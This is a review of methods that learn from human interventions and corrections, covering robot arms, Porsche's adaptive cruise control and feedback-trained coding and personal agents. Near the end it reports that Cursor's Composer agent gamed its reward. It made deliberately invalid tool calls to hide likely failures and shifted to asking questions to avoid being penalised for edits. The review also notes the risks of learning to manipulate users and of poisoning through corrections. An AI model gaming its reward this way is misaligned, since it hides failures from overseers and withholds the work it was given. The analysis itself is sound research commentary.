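The policy favours actions with a high optimistic value. If the person moves the gripper left, that movement gets the bonus. The robot's earlier mistake doesn't get it, because the mistake's value depends on an estimate that includes only the task reward. In simulation, success stayed fairly steady as the researchers varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5. With a single critic, larger bonuses made the robot perform worse.

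The bonus should matter less over time, because corrections make up a shrinking share of the data once people stop intervening. That may not happen if a nervous person keeps taking over from a robot that no longer needs help.

In the comparison with four human supervisors, *Q-OIL* had the highest success rates, while HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within 8,000 steps on one task and 12,000 on the other. On a real arm with one supervisor, *Q-OIL*'s success rates on three tasks were 10–50% higher than those of competing methods, with almost 30% less human effort. The researchers then used it to improve a large pretrained model controlling two arms:

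| Task | Success with *Q-OIL* | Success with reinforcement learning plus copying | Share of steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a bag's side pocket (30 attempts) | 50% | 0% | 18.1% and 25.2% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube (10 attempts) | 70% | 30% | 10.7% and 23.8% |

The differences are large, but ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate. The advantage also depends on the quality of the corrections. When the simulated expert was perfect, methods that copied it did about as well.

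### Large robot models that learn from practice

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, combines corrections with practice on longer tasks. It uses a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. In the training method, RECAP, someone first labels each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network then learns to predict how many more steps the robot will need to succeed. Actions that turn out sufficiently better than this network predicted are labelled "positive", and the rest are labelled "negative". The model trains on all the actions with their labels. When the trained model is used, the developer supplies "positive" as an input so that it produces the better kind of action.

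RECAP also doesn't penalize takeovers. The second network labels the robot's actions before a takeover the same way it labels any others. But RECAP labels every action in a correction as positive, whatever that network predicts. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always provide good corrections. The pilot for *Q-OIL* suggests they don't, although its participants may have been less skilled than the company's operators.

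Amin and colleagues expect only limited help from corrections because taking over disrupts the robot's work, even experts vary in quality, and corrections can't teach subtle things such as overall speed. They therefore use corrections to fix large mistakes and leave the finer details to practice.

RECAP more than doubled the robot's hourly output at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved its failures. Training it to assemble cardboard boxes involved two rounds, each with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. Output fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. It is unclear how much the corrections contributed, because on T-shirts and shorts the robot's output rose by 50% over two rounds without any. Practice without corrections also mostly stopped the robot from folding shirts with the collar face down, and it then succeeded 97% of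 the time.

Researchers are still looking for better ways to use people's actions in reinforcement learning. *ReF-HIL* (2026) shapes the robot's value estimates around the actions people choose, and its tests on a real arm included precise assembly and handling soft objects. According to *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026), another method, HAPO, uses interventions to help pretrained robot models avoid unsatisfactory movements.

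### False alarms and unwatched driving

A penalty for takeovers teaches a system to avoid whatever alarms its supervisor, whether or not it is dangerous. RLIF's theory allows for needless takeovers, but it assumes that every acceptable action has the same small chance of causing one, so none looks much worse than another. Real needless takeovers follow patterns. In the Japanese experiment with a stopped vehicle, most of them came when an oncoming car was still far away.

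Suppose a car can pass a parked lorry at normal speed or crawl past it. Neither is dangerous, but 30% of drivers take over when the car passes at normal speed and only 5% when it crawls. Ignoring the discount, RLIF gives the normal pass a value of −0.30 and the crawl −0.05, so the car learns to crawl. That might be what drivers want if they took over because they enjoy cautious driving, but it is the wrong remedy if they doubted that the car had seen the lorry.

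The absence of a takeover can mislead the developer even more. RLIF gives a reward of 0 to any step that doesn't lead to a takeover, and EIL marks most such steps as good enough, whether or not anyone was watching. Suppose a car can pass the lorry in two ways. If it leaves plenty of room but swerves noticeably, 10% of drivers take over. If it passes smoothly with a hand's breadth to spare, 60% of attentive drivers would take over. But if the pass is so smooth that only one driver in ten looks up from their phone, only 6% of drivers take over, so the car learns to pass too close.

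The methods treat the same record quite differently:

| Method | Undisturbed driving | Just before a takeover | The person's actions | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIL | Good enough | Bad | Examples to copy | Staying within the person's limit |
| RLIF | No penalty | Penalty of −1, passed back to earlier steps | Extra experience, with no need to copy | Avoiding takeovers |
| HIL-SERL | Ordinary experience | No penalty | Extra experience | A classifier trained by the developer |
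| *Q-OIL* | Ordinary experience | No penalty | Small bonus and light copying | The task's own reward |
| RECAP | Judged by progress towards success | Judged by progress towards success | Always positive | A person's label for each attempt |

HIL-SERL, *Q-OIL* and RECAP do more to limit the damage from false alarms. If someone takes over from a robot that was about to succeed, these methods don't penalize the robot for the takeover. The robot may learn from the unnecessary correction, but other attempts can still show that its original plan works. The methods also don't treat the absence of a takeover as approval by itself, because the robot has to complete the task to earn its reward.

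However, these methods lose much of the evidence about preferences. A classifier that checks whether the car got past the lorry would give the same reward for a gap of half a metre as for a metre and a half. If a driver takes over every time the gap is narrow, a method with no penalty for takeovers gives the system little incentive to widen it. The system might learn something by copying the driver's wider line, but it would treat that line as a way to get past the lorry, not as a sign that the driver objected to the narrow gap.

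*MILE* offers a partial alternative. Its probit model of the takeover decision doesn't have to treat a person who doesn't take over as completely satisfied, but it too assumes that the person was watching.

It would make sense for a car's developer to combine a reward for passing safely with a smaller penalty for takeovers that the driver confirms were about the driving. If a safe pass earned 1 and each such takeover subtracted 0.2, a pass that displeased 30% of drivers would still earn 0.94 on average. The car would earn more for a pass that displeased fewer people, but it wouldn't gain anything by stopping behind the lorry for good. If a camera shows that the driver was looking elsewhere, the developer should leave that stretch out when estimating how often the manoeuvre provokes a takeover, because giving it a reward of 0 would count the driver as satisfied.

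## A worked case: speed control that learns from pedal presses

In February 2026, Schwager and colleagues published a prototype of Porsche's speed-control function that records where a driver pressed a pedal and drives differently there next time. The existing function already uses the map to plan a speed for every point on the route. The prototype edits that plan for one driver, one stretch of road at a time, rather than training a new policy.

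The full procedure starts by picking out the voluntary interventions and finding the places where a driver makes them consistently. It then stretches each press backwards, averages it with the function's own speed, smooths the result and lets the driver try again. The simulator test skipped the first two steps, which the researchers developed separately on the recordings of the 17 Porsche commuters.

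### Choosing which presses to learn from

The commuters explained their interventions in voice notes, which few customers would do for long. In his doctoral thesis, *Optimization and Personalization of Assisted Driving Functions based on Implicit Driver Feedback*, Schwager (2026) trained classifiers to work out the reasons from vehicle data alone. He used 3,195 pedal presses, with several seconds of data from before and after each.

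The best classifier had an F1-score of 92.1% at deciding whether a press was worth learning from. This score combines the share of presses worth learning from that the classifier accepted with the share of its accepted presses that were worth learning from. A rule that accepts every accelerator press and rejects every brake press would have scored 75.1%. When the classifier had to choose among 29 specific reasons, its score fell to 77.7%. The classifier's scores are probably a little high, because Schwager also used the test presses to decide when to stop training.

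The pedal presses "worth learning from" are not quite the same as the voluntary ones. Schwager left out preferences about the distance to the car in front, because they don't belong to a particular place. He included corrections of wrong speed limits, because a local change to the speed plan fixes those too. This works for the driver concerned, but the map stays wrong for everyone else.

The classifier is much better at recognising drivers who want to go faster than drivers who want to go slower. Among presses worth learning from, it accepted over 90% in every accelerator category but only 50–75% in the brake categories. It would have kept about 38 of the 70 brake presses by drivers who wanted to take a turn more slowly, and also about 16 of the 148 that drivers made because of traffic at a turn. The vehicle data describe the car in front but not crossing traffic, so the two kinds of braking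 can look identical.

The controls may add to this bias. A driver who presses the accelerator only has to let go for the function to resume, but one who brakes has to switch it back on. In the choice model, slowing the car down has a higher *c*, so a mild wish to go slower is less likely to be recorded. A car that learned from these presses could gradually come to drive faster than its driver wants.

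Schwager also removed accidental presses from the training data. The classifier therefore had no labelled examples of them to learn from, and could easily misclassify a slip of the foot as a wish to go faster.

Checking for consistency should catch many of these errors. *Adjustment of an Assisted Driving Function Based on Driver-Initiated Takeovers* (Schwager, Svaral and colleagues, 2024) examined whether drivers did the same thing each time they passed the same place. The measure is the share of passes on which the driver intervened, counting only passes on which they could have. A pass behind a slower car doesn't count, since the driver had no room to speed up.

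The thesis found little support for the usual way of personalising a car, which is to change a general setting such as how fast it takes bends. The commuters sped up on 66.3% of their passes through roundabouts, but did nothing on 32.3% and slowed down on 1.4%. A general setting rarely fitted even individual drivers. Only four of the 17 intervened in the same direction on at least 90% of their passes through any one type of location (in all four cases, roundabouts). One driver sped up on 80.6% of turns and slowed down on 12.9%, so a general increase would have made some turns worse.

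Drivers were more consistent at individual places. Schwager looked at 1,185 combinations of a driver and a place with at least three usable passes:

| Share of passes with an intervention | Interpretation | Share of the 1,185 |
|---|---|---|
| At least two-thirds, in the same direction | Change the speed here for this driver | 29.20% |
| Between a quarter and two-thirds | Inconsistent, so leave the speed alone | 11.56% |
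| A quarter or less | No change needed | 59.24% |

The 2024 paper had reported consistent interventions at 24.9% of places. The thesis also reports that 84.13% of the preference-based interventions at these 1,185 combinations happened where the driver was consistent, so local changes could in principle remove most of them.

The thresholds are lenient, as Schwager acknowledges, because most places had only a few usable passes. A driver who decided by coin toss at each of three passes would count as consistent half the time. The lack of an intervention on the first pass is also weak evidence, since the commuters intervened less on their first drive than on later ones. With months of data from customers' cars, a developer could set much stricter thresholds.

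Consistency can help filter out pedal presses caused by a slipped foot or a rushed morning, which are unlikely to recur at the same roundabout. But a driver who keeps doubting that the car will slow down for a particular bend will keep braking there, so consistency can't filter out presses caused by distrust.

### From a press to a new speed

To allow for late reactions, the algorithm stretches each press backwards along the road. It moves every recorded point according to

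new position = old position − *α* × (end of the press − old position)

The stretch factor *α* is 0.5. If a driver presses the accelerator from 1,000 to 1,100 metres along the route, the start of that interval moves back by half its length, to 950 metres. The end stays at 1,100, so the midpoint moves from 1,050 to 1,025.

The start can't move back by more than the distance the car covers in three seconds. At 65 km/h that is about 54 metres, so the shift of 50 metres is just within the limit. Without this limit, a press three times as long would move the start back 150 metres and overwrite a long stretch that the driver may have liked. For safety, the algorithm also stretches presses less near sharp bends.

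The rule roughly estimates how late a press was from how long it lasted. It moves a half-second tap back by only about a quarter of a second, which is less than most people's reaction time, but it moves a press back a lot when the driver reacts promptly and keeps the pedal down. The researchers chose the factor by inspecting data from earlier trials, not by measuring drivers' delays.

Stretching can leave a jump in speed at the new starting point. Suppose the car slows from 70 to 60 km/h between 950 and 1,000 metres and plans to stay at 60, but the driver then accelerates to 80 by 1,100 metres. After stretching, the press begins at 950 metres with a recorded speed of 60, although the car was doing 70 there. The algorithm adds 10 km/h at the start of the press and shrinks this addition steadily to zero by the end. It then averages the result with the planned speed:

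| Position | Planned speed | Driver's speed after stretching and joining | New speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 m | 70 km/h | 70 km/h | 70 km/h |
| 1,025 m | 60 km/h | 75 km/h | 67.5 km/h |
| 1,100 m | 60 km/h | 80 km/h | 70 km/h |

Finally, a filter smooths the speed by fitting short curves through neighbouring points. The function uses the result as its plan for the next drive, and the driver can correct it again.

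Schwager and colleagues average the speeds instead of copying the driver's because drivers overcorrect and may not want the car to drive as they do. One of the commuters pressed the accelerator four times while the car was slowing for two successive speed limits. Each time the driver let go, the function began slowing the car towards its planned speed again. Copying the driver's speeds would have reproduced all four surges, although the driver's voice note asked for later and smoother braking.

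In the table's example, averaging gives the right speed if the driver wanted 70 km/h and overshot to 80. If the driver wanted 80, the car is still 10 km/h too slow on the next drive. A second press to 80 raises the speed to 75, and a third raises it to 77.5. The gap halves each time until it is too small for the driver to bother correcting. Averaging therefore protects against overreaction, but drivers who press accurately have to make the same correction several times.

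Unlike pedal presses, set-speed changes are copied without averaging. A change made shortly after a new speed limit begins applies to the whole section with that limit. Copying seems sensible because a driver who chooses a speed with a lever is less likely to overshoot than one pressing a pedal. But the commuters mostly used the lever to exceed the limit, and a function that stores such a choice will speed on every later drive without any further input from the driver.

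### Testing the adaptive function

Schwager and colleagues tested the algorithm in a driving simulator on a moving platform with 43 regular users of driver assistance, whom they had recruited internally. The route, a winding 4.5 km country road with a small village, took about three and a half minutes to drive.

After two practice drives, each participant drove twice with the ordinary function and intervened whenever they liked. They then drove once without intervening and rated the function. The adaptive version started with what it had learned from the second drive with interventions. Participants again drove twice with interventions, and the adaptive version updated its speeds after each drive. They then drove with the final speeds without intervening and rated the adaptive version.

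| Measure | Ordinary function | Adaptive function |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (1–5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speed profile (1–5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Share of driving time with any intervention active | 54.68% | 22.97% |
| Share with a pedal intervention active | 22.32% | 12.04% |
| Share with a set-speed change active | 39.76% | 12.42% |

All of these differences were statistically significant. The speed profile covers how fast the car drove on straights and in bends, and when and how strongly it sped up or slowed down. Of the 43 participants, 40 rated the adaptive function's speed profile higher. This is good evidence that people liked the resulting speeds. Asking for ratings is also a more useful test than measuring how closely a car imitates someone's manual driving.

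The intervention rates measure time, so one change made with the lever can count as a minute of intervention if the new speed stays in force for a minute. With the ordinary function, the driver had to make the same change on every drive, and it counted each time, while the adaptive function remembered it, so only new changes counted. This fairly measures how much drivers still had to correct, but it makes the set-speed figure fall almost automatically. The 46% fall in the pedal figure is more convincing.

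Everyone tried the ordinary function first, because the adaptive one needed their interventions to learn from. By the time they rated the adaptive function, they had driven the same road eight times. They may have grown used to the simulator, or tired of correcting the speed control. The commuters intervened more after their first drive, which is somewhat reassuring. The briefing may also have affected the ratings. The researchers told participants that the functions adjusted themselves to drivers' preferences in some way, which wasn't true of the ordinary one, so some people may have marked it down for not adapting to them.

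The test also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from personalisation. The ordinary function never exceeds the speed limit, and it speeds up for a higher limit only after passing the sign. If most participants just wanted the car to drive faster, one faster setting for everyone might have pleased them nearly as much. The researchers could check this by having some participants drive with speeds learned from someone else.

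Six people were less satisfied overall with the adaptive function, and three gave both versions the same score. Only three people preferred the ordinary function's speed profile, so at least three of the six disliked something other than the speeds. Several drivers said they were less satisfied mainly because the function gave no explanation for its behaviour. The display might show a limit and a set speed of 70 km/h while the car drove faster or slower because of an earlier pedal press. Drivers suggested an icon or a short message, and the researchers warn that unexplained behaviour may make people feel unsafe. If a driver braked because of that unease, the function would learn from it as another correction, although the speed may have been right.

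The test version also learned from accidental presses, and averaging probably made these mistakes harder to undo. If a slipped foot raises the planned speed from 60 to 70 km/h, braking back to 60 on the next drive lowers it only to 65. Sorting the presses and waiting for consistent behaviour should prevent most such mistakes, but the car would take longer to learn what the driver wants. The simulator test can't show whether drivers would put up with that. It also ended before interventions had stopped, so it is unclear whether they eventually would.

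### Earlier systems that learn from takeovers

Schwager and colleagues say they found no earlier driving function that keeps updating itself from the driver's interactions while it is active. Their Porsche project does have some close precedents. *Real-time Learning of Driving Gap Preference for Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control* (2023) describes a cruise control that adjusts its following distance during the drive when the driver presses a pedal, then updates its longer-term model of the driver after the trip. The Porsche project differs mainly in that it learns speeds for particular places and asks people whether they liked the result.

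*Accelerating the Evolution of Personalized Automated Lane Change through Lesson Learning* (Hu, Lei and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to lane changes. Its system uses takeovers to estimate a zone around other traffic in which the driver feels safe, then plans lane changes inside it. The system works out a preferred path by balancing its existing objectives against staying near the middle of the zone, then adjusts its reward function to favour such paths. Like the Porsche algorithm, it doesn't copy the driver's path.

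Because the zone describes positions relative to other vehicles, the system can apply what it has learned to new roads. The Porsche function can't do this, which also keeps it from wrongly applying a preference about one bend to every other bend. In simulation, Hu and colleagues' system needed an average of 13.8 rounds of learning, each triggered by a takeover, before takeovers stopped. Experience from earlier situations made learning 24% more efficient.

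Thirteen or fourteen takeovers would be a lot to ask of a driver who changes lanes only a few times a day. The method also assumes the driver feels unsafe wherever takeovers are frequent, so someone who takes over because they are in a hurry would teach the car to avoid positions that never worried them.

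## Learning from users' corrections of deployed software agents

Users can tell a software agent why they disagree with it and can often undo what it did, while a driver who disagrees with a car's speed has little more than two pedals and a lever to show it. This should make corrections of software easier to interpret, but people often leave out their reasons. The same correction can mean that the agent made a mistake, that this user wants something unusual, or that the user has only just worked out what they want.

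### What a correction may mean

| Correction | What it may mean besides a bad answer |
|---|---|
| Stopping a run | The user has seen enough to carry on alone, is tired of waiting or has changed their mind |
| Refusing an action | The user wants to do it themselves, wants to understand it first or isn't allowed to delegate it |
| Editing or reverting output | The text breaks a house style the agent didn't know about, the facts have changed, or the user wants to try another approach |
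| Rephrasing a request | The user forgot to mention a requirement, or is curious how the answer would change |
| Complaining | The user is impatient with the speed or cost, or still annoyed about an earlier failure |

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to build a login page, then stops it partway through and tells it to use the company's own login library. The agent made a mistake if the project's instructions named the library, but it did reasonable work given the information it had if the programmer was the only one who knew about the library.

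Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best figures on why people stop agents. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, users most often stepped in to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%). In 17% of interruptions, the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. In 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they changed the requirements.

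So at least 19% of the interruptions give little reason to think the agent had done bad work. The largest group is less helpful, because it combines the two cases in the login example. Claude itself assigned the reasons, and Anthropic couldn't check them by hand against the conversations because of its privacy rules.

### Approval and interruption as users gain experience

When Anthropic collected its data, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

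Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. Users who approve every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt, but once they let the agent run, they have to stop it when it goes wrong. This seems plausible, although people who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from the start, or may give the agent harder tasks, which lead to more interruptions. Either way, the 9% probably doesn't mean that experienced users were less satisfied.

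Approvals are weak evidence of satisfaction. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but Anthropic also suggests that reviewing them can become a habit. If a training method counted every approval as praise, it would include many that users gave without reading the prompt. A refusal is more likely to be deliberate, but refusals are rare and needn't come with a reason. They will presumably become rarer now that the default mode lets the agent work for longer without stopping. Silence will also be harder to interpret, because the programmer may be away from the computer.

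Users' answers to an agent's questions may be better evidence of their preferences than their interruptions. On complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and 35% of the times it stops itself, it does so to offer a choice between approaches. The user then chooses between stated options, so the developer doesn't have to guess what the user thought the agent was about to do. However, the choice only shows which of the agent's suggestions the user prefers, and the user may have wanted an approach the agent didn't think of.

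### How noisy ordinary conversations are

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback in two public collections of chatbot conversations. WildChat users had free use of GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations, while LMSYS users were mainly trying out and comparing models. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 108 conversations as praise, one of four types of negative feedback, or neither. The negative types were rephrasing a request, pointing out an error with a correction, pointing one out without a correction, and asking for missing information.

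The second message contained feedback in 30 of the 34 WildChat conversations and 43 of the 74 from LMSYS. The LMSYS share is probably inflated, because the conversations came from an earlier study's examples of feedback. Liu and colleagues also define feedback broadly. In one of their examples, a user sees a chart and asks for a y-axis label, which they take to imply that the first answer fell short. The model perhaps should have included the label, but the user may not have thought of it until they saw the chart.

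Praise can mislead too. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. The researchers read these prompts and found that users tended to praise the model for going along with improper requests. Training a model to repeat whatever earned praise would therefore reward it for complying with such requests.

Automatic labelling adds more errors. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini search the fully labelled conversations for feedback. It found only 36% of the messages containing feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

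Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint helps in training. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, either from the request alone or with the complaint included. They then trained two small models to copy 20,000 of these answers at a time, using each collection separately. On MT-Bench, a test with short questions written by people, including the complaints helped in three of the four comparisons and made almost no difference in the other. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users, including them lowered the score in all four comparisons, with the largest drop from 51.7 to 31.8.

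The researchers suggest that training a model to guess unspoken wishes may make it worse at following precise instructions. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe, receive one with cheese, and then say it should be vegan. A model trained on the rewritten vegan recipe learns to give vegan recipes to people who asked only for pasta.

The pasta example comes from *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), in which Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argue that feedback is more useful than the earlier results suggest. They used a language model to judge whether each complaint in a set of real conversations should apply to everyone who makes the same request. The model judged that 47.9% should, and a person who checked 165 of its judgments agreed with 86.1% of them. About half of the complaints may therefore be specific to the user or the occasion, so a developer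 who trains a shared model on all of them will often teach it one person's wishes.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept the complaints that applied to everyone and had two models revise the answers. The larger model resolved the problem in 89% of cases when given the complaint and 70% without it. For the smaller model, the rates were 53% and 26%. However, another language model judged whether each problem was resolved, and its judgments on these real conversations matched human ones only slightly better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24).

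A test with planted errors is more trustworthy, because the researchers knew what was wrong and the kappa was 0.81. In one example, they removed a condition from a database command so that it would delete every user account instead of only the inactive ones. The table shows how many percentage points different amounts of feedback added to the share of errors fixed.

| What the feedback says | Larger model | Smaller model |
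|---|---|---|
| How to fix the error | +9 | +32 |
| What the error is | +6 | +17 |
| Only that there is an error | +3 | +10 |

A bare complaint is still useful, but an edit that shows the right answer is roughly three times as useful. This comparison assumes the complaint is justified. If a user stops an agent because they have a meeting, telling the model it made an error would presumably make it look for one that isn't there.

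Don-Yehiya and colleagues also argue that automated judges undervalue feedback because they miss the errors it fixes. When only the answer revised with feedback fixed a planted error, the judge preferred it 55% of the time for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one. This serious weakness explains only part of the disagreement. In one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, the automated judge was given the complaint and still preferred the answer written with it only 48% of the time. The 2026 study also trained no models, so it can't show whether a better judge would have reversed the training results.

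### Learning from edits

An edit records what the agent wrote and what the user changed it to, and the two versions can form a preference pair for the loss described earlier. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), Gao, Taymanov and colleagues proposed describing the user's preference in words instead. They called the general problem PRELUDE and their method CIPHER.

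After each edit, CIPHER has a language model compare the draft with the edited version and describe what the user seems to like, such as short sentences without jargon. It stores the description together with the document that prompted it. For a new task, it finds the most similar earlier documents, combines their descriptions and adds the result to the agent's instructions. The model's weights don't change, and because the description is stored as text, the user can read and correct it.

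The researchers tested CIPHER on summaries and emails, with GPT-4 playing the user, and measured how much the simulated user still had to edit. They had given the simulated users their preferences, so it was reasonable to treat the edits as expressions of those preferences. With real users, the developer first has to establish that edits reflect preferences.

Suppose a finance manager has an agent draft a quarterly report. The agent writes that revenue grew by 12%, and the manager changes this to 8%. In the next quarter, revenue grows by 10% and inflation is 3%.

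| Reading of the edit | What happened | What should change | Next quarter's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The spreadsheet said 8% and the agent copied the wrong row | Train the agent, for all users, to read such spreadsheets correctly | 10% |
| Personal taste | 12% was correct, but the manager reports growth after inflation | Save the preference for this manager, or for the company if it is a house style | 7% |
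| New information | The spreadsheet said 12%, and the accounts department revised it after the agent had finished | Update the charts and summary in this report; don't train against the draft | 10%, perhaps after asking whether the figures are final |

A developer who mistakes the correction of an error for a matter of taste will save a preference the manager doesn't have, and the agent will write 7% in the next report when it should write 10%. Mistaking new information for the correction of an error is worse, because the preference pair then rewards the agent for writing 8% when its only source gave 12%, and enough pairs like this could teach it to make up figures.

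The edit looks identical in all three cases, so the developer needs to check what information the agent had. If the spreadsheet contained the 8% figure when the agent read it, the agent probably made an error. If someone changed the file afterwards, the figure is probably new information. If neither is true, the agent could ask the manager whether to report growth after inflation from now on. The manager can answer in a few seconds, and the agent doesn't have to wait for a safe moment to ask, as it would with a driver.

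A single edit often combines changes made for different reasons. Before saving a report, the manager might correct a figure, shorten a paragraph and add a sentence about a contract signed that morning. The developer should separate these changes before training the agent on them. Otherwise, the agent may learn that the manager likes reports to mention contracts.

### Turning the next message into a score and a hint

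OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that runs on the user's own computer. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps training such an agent while people use it. A separate judge model scores each of the agent's answers +1, −1 or 0, based on the answer and the user's reply to it. If the user replied "That worked", the answer would get +1, and if the user repeated the request, it would get −1.

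If the reply contains a useful correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge also writes a short hint. The system adds the hint to the original request and calculates how likely the model would have been to write each part of its answer had it seen the hint. The model with the hint then acts as a teacher for the model without it. For each word (strictly, each *token*, which may be only part of a word), the training signal is

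signal = *w* × (log probability with the hint − log probability without it)

Here *w* is the word's share of the probability among the few words the model was most likely to write at that point. The method also keeps the difference in brackets between −1 and 1, so that a few extreme values don't dominate the training.

Suppose an agent answers with a numbered list and the user asks for ordinary paragraphs. Without the hint, the model starts with "1." with probability 0.6 and "The" with probability 0.3. With the hint, these probabilities become 0.1 and 0.7. The log probability of "1." changes by −1.79, which the method limits to −1, and that of "The" changes by +0.85. If these are the only two words considered, their weights are 0.67 and 0.33, so the signals are −0.67 for "1." and +0.28 for "The". Training therefore makes the list less likely and the paragraph more likely.

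A score of −1 alone would discourage everything in the answer, including any correct calculations. The hint shows which parts to change, but many replies don't contain one. Wang and colleagues therefore train on both the score and the hint.

The judge writes three hints, and the system picks the one that least changes the model's existing list of likely words, because training becomes unstable when the teacher gives high probability to words the model would almost never write. In one experiment with a larger model, picking a hint at random raised the average number of sessions needed to learn a preference from 12.5 to 16.1, which was no better than the 15.8 needed when using the score alone.

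A language model simulated all the users in these tests: a student who wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted warm comments. The first message in each session didn't mention the user's preference. Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions it took before the agent's first answer satisfied the user in three sessions in a row. The table gives averages over five trials, and fewer sessions are better.

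| | Score and hint | Score only | Hint only | Mem0 | Cognee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three users sharing a model | 10.3 | 14.1 | 29.7 | 14.5 | 14.9 |
| A separate model for each user | 15.0 | 21.1 | 29.4 | 15.1 | 15.1 |

Mem0 and Cognee keep notes about the user and add them to later requests instead of training the model. When each user had a separate model, training was no faster than taking notes. Notes make every request longer, but a user can read and delete them. Notes seem the better choice for learning one person's tastes, unless training has some other advantage.

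Training was faster than notes when the three users shared a model. The researchers suspect this is because the three users' preferences are related. A simpler explanation may be that the system updates the model after every 16 samples, which three users produce sooner than one.

The first version of the work, published in March, used a different measure. The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"* reports that the student's personalisation score rose from 0.17 to 0.76 after eight updates, and the teacher's from 0.22 to 0.90.

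These results are good evidence that an agent can quickly learn a fixed preference from consistent complaints. But the preferences were unusually easy to recognise. The student objected to features such as bold text and numbered lists, and the teaching assistant objected to any response shorter than 100 tokens. The simulated users had no reason to change their minds or repeat a request out of curiosity. A real user might receive a good answer and then ask again with a new requirement, and a judge that mistook this for dissatisfaction would penalise the answer. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading or malicious corrections could poison the model.

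### Training on accepted and rejected suggestions

The company behind the code editor Cursor has trained its products on the behaviour of real users. Its Tab model predicts the programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, says that the model handles over 400 million requests a day and explains how the company trains it to show fewer unwanted suggestions.

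In a simplified version of the method, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model should show a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance, which has an expected reward of 0.15, and withhold one with a 10% chance, which has an expected reward of −0.15. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether it leads to other suggestions elsewhere in the code.

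Cursor's reinforcement learning method needs data from the current version of the model, so before each training step the company releases the latest version to users and collects their responses, which takes one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and people typed as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The main improvement was therefore probably fewer distractions, which the reward was designed to achieve.

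In the example, the developer chose the 25% threshold rather than learning it from users. A programmer who finds suggestions distracting might prefer 50%, but they can't show this by rejecting a suggestion, because a rejection looks the same whether the suggestion was slightly unhelpful or infuriating.

The definition of a rejection also affects what the model learns. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source setup for similar training that records a rejection if the user makes other edits or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who spends eleven seconds checking a long suggestion before accepting it would be recorded as rejecting it. This might teach the model to avoid suggestions that need careful reading, even if they are good.

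Cursor has since applied the approach to Composer, an agent that carries out longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it for regressions. It can release a new version about every five hours. When the company compared versions with real users, the updated agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses arrived 10.3% faster.

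The gains are modest, and the post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. But the comparison used real people doing their own work, a considerable advantage over simulated users. The first two measures still need interpretation. Code may stay because it is good or because nobody has looked at it, and in the quarterly report example, the agent's figure would not persist under any of the three readings of the edit.

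Composer also learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid tool request, such as a garbled instruction to read a file. Composer began making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from counting. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid requests as negative examples.

Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Users do want an agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, so the right number of questions depends on the request. Training on users' reactions can also teach a model to manipulate people into giving good feedback, and neither of these fixes addresses that problem.

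### Whose preference the model learns

When a developer pools corrections, people who make more of them have more influence. Suppose new and experienced users of a coding agent each account for half the turns and interrupt at the rates Anthropic found, 5% and 9%. Experienced users then supply 64% of the interruptions. They probably also use the agent more, which would raise their share. A model trained on the pool would mainly adapt to people who let agents run and step in late, although beginners may need it to explain more.

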